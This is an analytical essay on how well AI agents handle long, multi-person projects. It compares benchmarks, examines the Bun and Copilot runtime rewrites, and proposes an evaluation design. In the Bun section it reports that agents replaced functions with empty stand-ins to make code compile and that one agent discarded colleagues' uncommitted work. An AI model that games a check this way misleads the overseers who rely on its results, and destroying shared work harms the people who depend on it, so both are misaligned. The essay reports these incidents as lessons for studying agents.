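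Liu and colleagues compare benchmark designs and note that TheAgentCompany also includes feedback from a simulated manager and checks at intermediate points. It doesn't have a series of separate tasks in which the agent must keep working with the files it produced in earlier ones. The agent has to gather context from people, but only within one assignment at a time, and the company's aims and resources are set in advance.

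The best agent completed 24% of the 175 tasks in the first version of the paper and 30% in a 2025 revision. Those agents are several generations old, so the 30% score does not measure what today's agents can do. Two scores from early models are also too few to show whether agents improve at dealing with colleagues as fast as they improve at coding.

HiL-Bench, a more recent test on the Scale Labs leaderboard, isolates one part of the problem by measuring whether agents recognise that information is missing and ask a targeted question about it. An agent would need this skill if it came across the unexplained two-second wait in the payments code. Meta's Muse Wonder scores about 80 and GPT-6 Astra about 65, which suggests that current agents often have the skill, at least when the evaluator has deliberately left the information out and someone is available to answer.

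### One deliverable or one enormous program

GDPval and MirrorCode both leave out coordination, in almost opposite ways. GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work across 44 occupations. The agent gets a request and some reference files, and produces one deliverable, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts in the occupation compare the agent's work with a professional's version without knowing which is which. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the best model's work won or tied just under half of these comparisons, and by December GPT-5.2 had reached 71%.

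That result is impressive for work across so many occupations, but no one uses the deliverables afterwards, so the benchmark can't show whether an assumption in a spreadsheet would cause trouble in the next stage of a project. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to imply that AI could do a whole profession.

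Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, has much longer tasks, in which an agent must rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and bioinformatics tools. The agent can run the original program with any input and see the output. It also has the documentation and a set of example tests, but no internet access. It has to design the new program itself because it has no source code to translate.

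To pass, the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests. As Epoch AI explains, about a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one obscure command, so they don't count as solved under the benchmark's rule, though a customer would probably be happy with them. On one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human help.

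The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56% overall, the highest at the full release in mid-2026, and that every model failed the most complex programs. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 466* that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI doesn't think memory explains most of the result, because agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did seem to remember.

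MirrorCode shows that great length alone doesn't prevent an agent from completing a task. An error early in a 14-hour run could spoil everything after it, as in Ord's model, but the agent can run its tests at any time and find the error. It can also run the original program to check what the new one should do, which gives faster and more consistent answers than any human client could. Because the aim is simply to copy that program, departments such as finance and customer support can't disagree about it, as they might in other projects.

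Companies already use agents for this kind of work when they rewrite large programs in another language. The payments project differs from MirrorCode because the shop wants changes to its old system rather than an exact copy, and the people who will use the new system haven't agreed on those changes.

### The five tests compared

| Test | Human time | Dependencies | Changing requirements | Other people | Judge of success | Best score |
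|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliverBench | Weeks to months on the calendar | Later subtasks reuse the agent's earlier files | Yes, with 2 to 15 batches of new material | Simulated clients and reviewers | AI judge using expert criteria | 65 out of 100 |
| Remote Labor Index | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 | Between the files of one delivery | No | None | Human evaluators, as a client would | 21% |
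| TheAgentCompany | Not timed | Within one task | Some, through a manager's feedback | Simulated colleagues | Checks at set points | 30% in 2025 |
| GDPval | About 7 hours | Within one deliverable | No | None | Experts in the occupation | 71% in December 2025 |
| MirrorCode | 2 to 17 weeks for gotree | Between the parts of one program | No | None | Automatic tests, some hidden | 56% in mid-2026 |

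The last column can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty because they are scored differently. DeliverBench gives partial credit and the Remote Labor Index doesn't, so an agent that scores 65 out of 100 on DeliverBench may be about as good as one that scores 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

The human times are hard to compare as well. A calendar month in which a banker mostly waited for lenders might contain 40 hours of work or 160. DeliverBench therefore can't yet show how an agent's success on projects changes with their length in working hours, which someone extending a time horizon would want to know.

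### Whether time horizons predict project scores

The table lists models that have both a time horizon from METR, given in earlier sections, and a Remote Labor Index score from Scale Labs.

| Model | Time horizon | Remote Labor Index | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours 44 minutes | 2.1% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3.8% | 9 |
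| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 20.8% | 50 |

The order is nearly the same. Only the first two models swap places, and they are one project apart. But the comparison covers only five models, tested with different software and budgets. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so almost any two benchmarks would produce a similar order for models released between 2025 and late 2026. A stricter test would compare models released in the same month, which these figures don't allow.

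The horizon is much less useful for predicting the score itself. It more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but evaluators accepted only one more project. When it slightly more than tripled from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, they accepted forty more. Some of those forty must come from the larger budgets and the reviewing agent, but no fixed number of accepted projects per additional hour of horizon fits both increases.

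METR's curve also predicts far more success than GPT-6 Astra had on the freelance projects. With a horizon of 40 hours and the usual steepness, an agent should complete about 75% of tasks that take a person 11.5 hours, and a higher share of shorter ones. Half of the freelance projects are no longer than that, so GPT-6 Astra should have satisfied the client on at least 37% of all projects even if it had failed every longer one, but it did so on 21%.

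Adjusting the horizon downwards wouldn't solve this, because length isn't what makes these projects hard. The Center for AI Safety grouped them by how long the professionals had taken and found that the agents' success stayed flat or rose slightly with length. For example, agents can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person writes down quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a professional hours. Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak effect of length in their survey of ordinary job tasks. If an agent succeeds on a fifth of projects at every length, it has no 50% horizon for that work.

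On MirrorCode, by contrast, METR's curve seems to underestimate agents. A task of two working weeks is almost seven times as long as Opus 4.6's horizon, and the curve would give that model about a 16% chance of completing it. Its successor, Opus 4.7, passed all but one test on a program that may have needed much more than two weeks of work. One program doesn't establish a success rate, but METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its main suite because the specification is so precise, or because companies already train their models on similar tasks.

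A single model can score very differently on different kinds of work. On the Scale Labs leaderboards, Fable 5.1 solves 99% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long software tasks from public repositories, but satisfies the client on 18% of freelance projects.

No model scored here took both DeliverBench and the Remote Labor Index, so the scores can't show whether the two tests agree. DeliverBench's own results do allow a comparison between tasks and projects. The same two models come first and the same two come last whether they are ranked by subtask score or by delivery score. DeepSeek drops from third on the subtasks to fifth on delivery, and Qwen and Kimi each move up one place. But Qwen and DeepSeek were less than a point apart on the subtasks overall. On the interior design project, DeepSeek led Qwen by five points on the subtasks, while Qwen led by half a point on the delivery.

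## Whether agents can take over the coordination or remove the need for it

The strongest reply to the claim that glue work will hold agents back is that much of a project's coordination exists only because no one person can do or know everything. An agent that did the whole refund release itself, for example, would have no tester to notify and no second developer to consult. So agents might need far less glue work than people do, even if the sociologists were right about how much people do.

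### One worker or many copies

A company could give the whole project to one agent. This is more practical than giving it to one person, because an agent usually needs a fraction of the time a person would, so there is less need to split the work to meet a deadline.

A project could also use many copies of the same model, all working from one shared record. By Brooks's count, 64 people form 2,016 pairs who may have to talk to each other. If 64 agents each read and update the shared record, there are only 64 links to maintain, and a new copy can start as soon as it has read the record.

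Both arrangements depend on memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long project it has to keep reliable notes that later sessions can find. Each session still has to hand work off to the next, even though the same model runs both.

They also depend on access to the relevant information. A shared record contains only what somebody wrote down, and a former colleague may be the only person who remembers why the payments code waits two seconds.

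The assumption about authority is the hardest to meet. An agent, like the telephone company's developers, may know exactly what to change and still need permission from the code's owner, who is responsible for it. Even if one agent worked for both finance and customer support, the two departments would disagree about what the payments project is for.

### Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, while Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. The agents ran a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's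 public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the company has a commercial interest in his account.

Sumner chose the aim and made the main design decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. After three hours of discussion, Claude wrote a guide to the translation rules. Agents then worked out when the program should free each piece of memory and recorded this in a table for other agents to use. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

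The agents worked in groups of four. One translated a file, two reviewed the result, and the fourth applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents ran at once. They coordinated through the guide, the table and the software that assigned the work, rather than by negotiating with each other.

Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, or roughly four hours per file. Splitting the work by file therefore turned a project far beyond any agent's time horizon into tasks well within it. Under METR's rule against divisible work, the port would not count as a 6,000-hour task.

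The files still had to work together, however. On 4 May, the first day of commits, the agents added nearly 800,000 lines, compared with about a million in the final change, but none of the code worked yet. Most of the remaining ten days went into the glue work of making the parts fit, and the agents did nearly all of it. The software divided about 16,000 compiler errors among the agents, which then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

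The agents were worse at sharing a workspace. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside all the unfinished changes in the shared folder, another brought them back, and then an agent ran a command that discards uncommitted work. The agents were competing for a shared resource, one of the dependencies on Malone and Crowston's list. This dependency remains even if every worker knows the same things. Differences in knowledge didn't cause the conflict here, since all the agents were copies of one model and had the same guide. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid such commands, then divided the agents among four folders, because a separate folder for each agent would have filled the disk.

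Sumner also had to notice when the agents misunderstood an instruction. When told to get every component to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner deliberately kept reviewing agents from seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code. They saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. Giving the whole project to a single agent with a complete memory would remove some coordination but also this independent check.

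When all the tests passed, Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a sceptical developer's blog post, found that Bun still had no new release on 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. Users of the stable version were still running the old code, though the team had also spent that time on security reviews and improvements.

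### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub's Copilot runtime manages sessions, tools and model calls for its coding agents. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the runtime's move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub says that a rewrite of this size wasn't practical before agents.

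GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense. The engineer, Toub, had teammates who reviewed the work and built the parts that let programs in other languages use the runtime.

GitHub's team wanted to embed the runtime directly in programs written in six languages. It ported one component at a time into the main code and shipped 135 releases during the port, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts, but it let GitHub keep improving its product while the port was under way.

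Speed also affects how much coordination a rewrite needs. Sumner says that rewriting Bun by hand would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features. The agents took eleven days, so the team largely avoided having to keep an old and a new version in sync. GitHub's team, whose project took 14 weeks, had to plan for that.

Toub estimated that the project cost about $120,000 in model use and took three weeks of Toub's own time, compared with a year or two for a whole team. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Three 40-hour weeks allow a little under an hour for each pull request. That is too little time to read the code, and Jovanović says that no human read all of it. The project also took more than three weeks of human work, because that figure leaves out the teammates'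 time.

GitHub moved its products to the Rust runtime in stages. It announced on 28 August that its command-line tool now ran on the new runtime, though the tool's terminal interface stayed in TypeScript (GitHub, 2026). In early October, running the new runtime inside another program was still optional.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim? | Sumner | GitHub's team |
| Who divided the work? | Sumner chose the stages, and software handed out files and errors. | The team, with one component per pull request. |
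| Who resolved conflicts? | Agents fixed code that didn't fit, and Sumner changed the rules when agents collided. | Agents wrote most of the code, and teammates reviewed it. |
| Who ran the tests? | Agents and automatic test servers, with a final check by Sumner. | Automatic tests, alongside human review. |
| Who decided it was finished? | Sumner for the merge, and Bun's team for the release. | GitHub, one product at a time. |

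Both ports needed far less human work than a team would have put in. People still intervened throughout, so neither is project automation in the strict sense.

### How an old program serves as a specification

In both projects, agents could find out what the new program should do without asking anyone. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, so the same tests work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Linux, the tests make nearly 1.4 million separate checks. If a test passes on the old version and fails on the new one, an agent can investigate the difference. MirrorCode's agents could run the original program to see what the new one should do.

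Somebody still had to settle the aim. Bun's developers had been deciding how it should behave since 2021, and the tests record many of those decisions. The port reused this earlier glue work, much as a routine hip replacement does in Strauss's account.

A failed test doesn't always show which version is right. One test expected Bun to report an error when a configuration file contained 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file, so it failed the test. Somebody has to decide whether users need the error or only need Bun not to crash.

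Tests also miss behaviour that nobody thought to check. Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed. In one, a placeholder number cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. In another, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the fault didn't appear in debug builds.

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites are especially suitable for agents because the program already exists, although agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. New products are harder because developers often work out what to build by trial and error.

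Companies may also favour rewrites when they want to show what agents can do. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes a public demonstration in which an OpenAI engineer chose to rewrite an existing tool in Rust with full compatibility. The two ports are good evidence that agents can join hundreds of parts when a machine can detect the mismatches, but much weaker evidence about projects where people haven't agreed on what the result should be.

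### When agents have to work with each other

Sumner's agents rarely had to agree on anything, whereas CooperBench (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work that requires agreement. Its more than 600 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task gives two coding agents different features to add to the same program. Either feature can be built without the other, but the two changes may conflict. The agents can message each other, and they succeed only if their combined code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent builds both features alone.

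On average, pairs of agents succeeded about 30% less often than single agents. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs completed about a quarter of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Agents sent vague, badly timed or inaccurate messages. Even when communication worked, they didn't always do what they had promised, and they were often wrong about what their partner would do.

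In CooperBench, a single agent did better than agents working together on the same features, which supports giving the whole project to one agent. The result is also evidence against the idea that copies of a model will coordinate easily because they are alike. However, the models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may cooperate better. Bun's port also suggests that how the agents are organized matters as much as the model, since a supervisor and fixed rules replaced most of the kind of negotiation that went wrong in CooperBench.

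More communication won't necessarily solve coordination problems. People tend to do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, and agents may do the same. A group chat gives every agent the same information without making any of them responsible for acting on it. If an agent in the payments project notices that the checkout and the reporting tool use different units, it may report this to the group and carry on with its own work. It might help to make one agent responsible for checking that the parts fit together, as many companies do with people.

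### New work for the supervisor

Agents also create new articulation work. Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output for faults and having Claude change the process that produced them. In GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026), a developer who changed 345 files with agents in under three days advises others to "over-explain your assumptions" and plan with the agent before it edits anything. Experienced colleagues would already share many of those assumptions.

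Work can pile up waiting for review. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. The count doesn't show how many were duplicates or experiments that nobody meant to merge. But if even a tenth of the additional pull requests each needed half an hour of a person's attention, reviewing them would take more than three hours a day.

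Work that runs over several sessions also requires restoring the state of the project. In Çögenli's mobile app project, an AI assistant and a founder with no technical background exchanged 843 turns over five sessions. Their work included design and specification, but also restoring continuity and using project materials kept outside the conversation.

Çögenli analysed this record twice, once with Claude and once with ChatGPT. Both times, the focus shifted from how much the assistant could recall to whether the project remained usable. Better memory may therefore not remove handoffs, since an agent might retrieve three versions of the shop's refund policy and someone would still have to say which one is current. The analysis with Claude led to the idea of continuity labour, while the one with ChatGPT described the project's state as spread over many places and not equally usable in all of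 them. This is one researcher's study of one project, and it does not measure the hours involved, so it shows that the work exists but not how much of it there is.

Çögenli cites earlier research that found similar work elsewhere. Boulus-Rødje and colleagues (2024) studied academics' own use of generative AI for four months and found that maintaining a working relationship with it took articulation work. Fox and colleagues (2023) studied frontline workers who had to calibrate, troubleshoot and repair automated systems, and called this work "patchwork". Sarkar (2023) argues that calling AI a collaborator can hide human labour. GitHub's slogan, for example, leaves out the teammates who reviewed the code.

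### Which glue work remains

Agents have largely automated the glue work that a compiler or a test can check. In Bun's port, they found parts that didn't fit together, recovered from most technical failures and gathered context that was already in the code. None of this is specific to translation. In the payments project, an agent could probably find and fix the mismatch between cents and euros, as long as somebody had written a test that sends a payment through both programs.

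Sumner, as supervisor, took over dividing the work, sharing out the machine and noticing misunderstood instructions. Even if Sumner worked twelve hours a day, this took 132 hours before the merge, about 2% of the 6,000 hours that the three engineers would have needed. There is no obvious reason why a person has to do this work. Claude was already rewriting the instructions once Sumner had described what was wrong, so it mainly lacked the ability to notice the problem without being told. Better models may well learn to do that.

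Other parts of coordination depend on who has the right to decide: settling the aim, getting resources that another team controls, keeping commitments to other people and deciding that the work is done. An agent can work out how many payments would fail under each provider and draft a recommendation, but a better forecast doesn't give it the right to choose between what finance and customer support want. Someone can answer for a result without reading every line, as GitHub's port shows, but customers and colleagues still need someone they can hold to a promise.

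A company can let an agent make some of these decisions without waiting for a better model. The shop's owner could authorise the agent to launch the new payments system if fewer than three payments in a thousand fail, and to delay it otherwise. The agent would then decide when the work was finished, but the owner would still have to explain the failed payments to customers.

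## How to build an evaluation that includes coordination

Before letting an agent decide when to launch a payments system, the shop's owner would want to know how well agents handle projects where nobody has done the glue work for them. Existing project benchmarks don't measure this well, because they fix the aim, the resources or the client's wishes in advance. An evaluator can build a better test from projects that people are doing anyway.

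### Choosing the projects

The evaluator first decides which projects the results should describe. For example, the population could be every software project that several online shops start in the next six months and that ends up taking about 40 hours of staff time. The evaluator lists all of these projects and draws a random sample. Picking projects that are easy to score would bring back the original problem, since those tend to have clear goals and involve few people. Some projects will be unusable, perhaps because their files are full of customers' addresses, and the evaluator should publish how many were excluded and why.

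An organisation without a list of its work has to make one first. Anthropic did this for its index of AI-led work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research.

Participants shouldn't choose the projects, as METR's trials of developer productivity showed. In the first, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in the first half of 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. According to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), these choices probably made AI look less useful than it was. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably worsened the selection. If the evaluator draws the sample from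 a complete list, participants can't hold back the projects that suit agents best.

### Recording the glue work

During each project, staff note in a diary every half hour whether they are working on a listed task or on one of the eight kinds of glue work. Diaries are never perfectly accurate, so an observer should also sit with a few people for a day or two, as Perry and colleagues did with the telephone developers. Reconstructing a finished project from e-mails and calendars takes less effort but misses most conversations.

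The diaries also need a separate column for waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a human. If an evaluator recorded only the minutes people worked, an agent that waited overnight for a one-word answer would look almost independent.

How long a task takes a person now depends on which AI tools they have and how used to them they are. *Cyborg evals*, a LessWrong post, argues that today's engineers are slower without AI than engineers were before they had it. It imagines a METR task that took 8 hours in 2024 and now takes 20 without AI. Timing new tasks without AI would then make them look 2.5 times as long. That is 1.3 doublings, or almost five months of progress at the recent pace. Letting people use AI creates the opposite error, making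 tasks look shorter. The evaluator should at least record the tools each person used, and shouldn't mix the times with METR's older ones as if they were equivalent.

### Keeping the raw materials

Suppose one of the sampled projects is the release that lets customers take a refund as store credit, and it took 40 hours. The agent should begin with the material the staff had at the start and receive the later material when they did.

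| What the evaluator keeps | In the refund release | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory documents | The help page allows 30 days for a refund and the terms of sale allow 14. | Notice the conflict and find out which is right. |
| People to ask | An accountant knows how the shop has to record unspent credit. | Work out whom to ask, and ask before writing the code. |
| A mid-course change | Halfway through, the manager decides that customers can't transfer credit to each other. | Update every part that the change affects. |
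| A break between sessions | A new session starts with only the files and messages that the last one left. | Leave usable notes, and read them. |

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, shows what such materials look like outside software. Its 50 simulated clients' cases contain 1,789 files, including incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that either date preserved a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't warn her that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027. Anna hadn't asked about that, so an evaluator who rewrote her request as a clear question would have removed the hardest part of the work.

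Surge AI sells training and evaluation data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents still fail, but the design is good.

The evaluator must also decide who will accept the result before any agent starts. For the refund release, this could be the head of customer support, who asked for it. That person writes down what would make the release unusable, then judges each version as a whole without knowing which condition produced it. As in the audit of passed runs, the evaluator mixes in the version that the staff originally built.

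### Logging help in minutes

Evaluators often count how many times a person had to step in. In Nazarova's *Fable and Opus build a multiplayer feature*, Fable needed four prompts to build a feature for editing a document together, and Opus needed eight. That is informative about the two models, but a prompt can take ten seconds to write or half an hour. The log should therefore give minutes, including the time someone spent reading the agent's work before deciding what to say. For the refund release, it might look like this:

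| Minutes of help | Time the agent waited | What the coordinator did | Kind of glue work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 minutes | Explained that the 14-day limit is out of date | Gathering context |
| 5 | 3 hours | Got the agent a slot on the test server | Negotiating resources |
| 20 | 21 hours | Settled with the accountant whether credit expires | Settling the aim |
| 8 | None | Spotted an e-mail template that still promised cash | Noticing that parts do not fit |

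The agent needed 45 minutes of help and spent about 24 hours waiting for it. The log should also record whether the agent asked for each piece of help, because an agent that asks about the expiry date does part of the glue work itself instead of leaving the coordinator to find the mistake in the e-mail.

The evaluation should record colleagues' answers separately from interventions. A human employee would also ask an accountant questions, so a reply counts as an intervention only if it corrects or redirects the agent's work, but answering still takes up the accountant's time.

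### The same projects in three conditions

To measure what missing glue work costs, the evaluator runs each project in three conditions.

| Condition | What the agent gets | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | Clean tasks in order, each with a brief that supplies the aim, the context and the required format | None after the briefs |
| Whole | The original request and all the raw materials | Colleagues answer when the agent asks them |
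| Coordinated | The same as in the whole condition | A coordinator can step in at any time and logs every minute |

Everything else stays the same, including the model, the budget and the person who accepts the result. The mid-course change happens in every condition, but in the divided condition it comes as a revised brief that names the affected tasks. In all three conditions, the agent has to build on its own earlier files. If the evaluator replaced faulty files with correct ones in the divided condition, agents would do better there for a reason largely unrelated to glue work.

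Suppose agents succeed on 60% of the divided projects and 40% of the whole ones. The glue work that the divided projects leave out then lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. On METR's curve with the usual steepness, a time horizon two and a half times shorter would lower it by the same amount, which is equivalent to losing about five months of progress.

Suppose also that writing the briefs takes nine hours per project, and that coordinators raise success on whole projects from 40% to 55% by spending two and a half hours on each. Each additional accepted project then takes 45 hours of human work with briefs (9/0.2), more than the 40 hours a person needs to do the project, and about 17 hours with coordination (2.5/0.15). In this example the shop should hire a coordinator rather than write perfect briefs, even though the briefs give the higher success rate.

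The difference between the divided and whole conditions measures glue work only approximately. Whoever writes the briefs may know how the project turned out, and so write better ones than any manager could have on the first day. To prevent this, the writer should see only the material that was available at the time. Shorter tasks may also be easier simply because the agent has less to keep track of. An evaluator who has the resources for a fourth condition could give the agent all the briefs at once, as a single job, to separate the two effects.

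If agents do equally well in the divided and whole conditions, either they handled the glue work or the projects contained little of it, and the staff's diaries show which. Agents might even do better on whole projects, because a brief can leave out something they would have found in the raw materials.

### How many projects, and what they cost

Project benchmarks are often too small to detect a difference like this. For independent samples, the number of projects needed in each condition is

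n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 60% and 40%, n is 97, and for 55% and 45% it is about 390, while DeliverBench has 11 projects.

Running the same projects in every condition, or pairing, can reduce the number of projects needed, because easy projects tend to succeed in all conditions and hopeless ones tend to fail in all of them. Only projects whose outcomes differ between conditions provide evidence about the gap. Suppose 25% of projects succeed only when divided and 5% succeed only when whole. The difference is still 20 points, but 57 projects are enough to detect it. If success in one condition were unrelated to success in the other, the evaluator would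 need about 100 even with pairing. Agents tend to repeat both their successes and their failures on a given task, so pairing is likely to reduce the number. Pairing is also easier with agents than with people, since an agent can start each run with no memory of the last.

Human baselines are the largest expense. METR has offered experts $200 to $350 an hour, so one baseline for a 40-hour project costs $8,000 to $14,000. Three independent samples of 97 would need 291 baselines, costing $2.3 million to $4.1 million. With pairing, the same 57 baselines can be used for all three conditions, costing $456,000 to $798,000.

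The shops' own records can replace most of these baselines, since their staff do the projects anyway. But the records show hours for people who know the organisation, while METR's scale uses newcomers' hours. Paying outsiders to repeat ten of the projects would cost $80,000 to $140,000 and give a rough conversion between the two.

The other costs are smaller. At $150 per run, the budget that the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5, three runs of 57 projects would cost about $26,000. Coordinators who spend two and a half hours on each would add $29,000 to $50,000.

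Coordinators remember earlier runs, so nobody should coordinate the same project twice. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, gives similar advice for tests of people working with AI. It estimates that running 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000 per new model.

The sample size accounts only for chance differences between projects, and results may differ even more between companies. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses METR's 2025 trial, assuming that such effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could give anything from −55% to +193%, so the original slowdown was compatible with a large speed-up elsewhere. Drawing the 57 projects from six companies is therefore more useful than drawing them all from one.

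### Testing whether glue work improves a forecast

Measuring glue work is worthwhile for a forecaster only if projects with more of it fail more often than their length and the agent's horizon predict. A gap between the divided and whole conditions wouldn't show this, because glue work could lower success equally on every project, in which case a single correction to the time horizon would be enough.

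To test this, the evaluator runs several models with different horizons on the whole projects and extends METR's curve. The population should now include projects of different lengths, rather than only 40-hour ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(log₂ H − log₂ t) − c × g + d × g × log₂(H / 40)

As before, H is the horizon and t is the length. Now p is the chance that someone accepts the project, and g is the share of the project's human hours that people spent on glue work. If a, c and d are zero, the equation gives METR's curve. The coefficient c measures how much glue work lowers p for a model with a 40-hour horizon, and d measures how that effect changes as horizons grow. Runs of one project tend to succeed or fail together, so the equation also needs a term for each project that allows it to be harder or easier than others with the same t and g.

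Suppose c is 4 and b is the usual 0.6. Raising the share of glue work from 10% to 40% then lowers the log-odds by 1.2, which reduces a 50% chance of success to 23%. Making the project four times longer would have the same effect.

The evidence favours measuring glue work if the confidence interval for c lies above zero and the equation predicts results on new projects better with g than without it. Predictions for new projects matter more, because almost any extra variable improves the fit to old data. The evaluator should also test the equation on a few models released after the fit.

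If c is close to zero, and its interval is narrow enough to exclude any effect that matters, duration and time horizon are sufficient for the prediction. An upper limit of 1 would be low enough, because 30 percentage points more glue work would then offset at most half a doubling of the time horizon, or about two months of progress. A wide interval around zero would be inconclusive.

The sign of d matters most for distant forecasts. If d is zero, glue work delays success by a constant number of doublings. If d is positive, the delay shrinks as models improve. If d is negative, the delay grows because agents are improving more slowly on projects with a lot of glue work.

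This test needs more projects than the comparison of conditions. Suppose the share of glue work has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across projects, and projects' log-odds vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 2. Even with enough runs to measure each project's success rate well, a study of 57 projects would detect a c of 4 only about 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take 87 projects. Showing that c is below 1 when it is really zero would take about 700. A first study could therefore find a large effect but couldn't rule out a moderate one.

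The evaluator also has to choose the measure of glue work in advance, because anyone who tries enough measures will eventually find a predictor by luck. Errors in the diaries, by contrast, make a real predictor look weaker.

### Cheaper methods

An organisation that can't afford to run 57 projects can start with records it already has. In February 2026, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether such transcripts could put an upper bound on productivity gains. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

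Transcripts of real work cost very little to collect, and an evaluator can count the corrections in them. But they leave out the corrections a scientist makes by hand, the conversation that settled the project's aim, and the projects nobody tried to give to an AI.

A randomised trial avoids some of these gaps. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

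Nobody in this design has to work without AI, so it avoids the refusals that spoiled the trial of developers. Counting only active time also makes it easier to handle people running several agents at once, which made Becker and colleagues' measurements of time per task unreliable. But the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and its task, a single script with a numerical goal, involves almost no coordination. An evaluator could keep the design but replace the script with the refund release, and measure the active minutes each coordinator needs before the head of customer support accepts the result.

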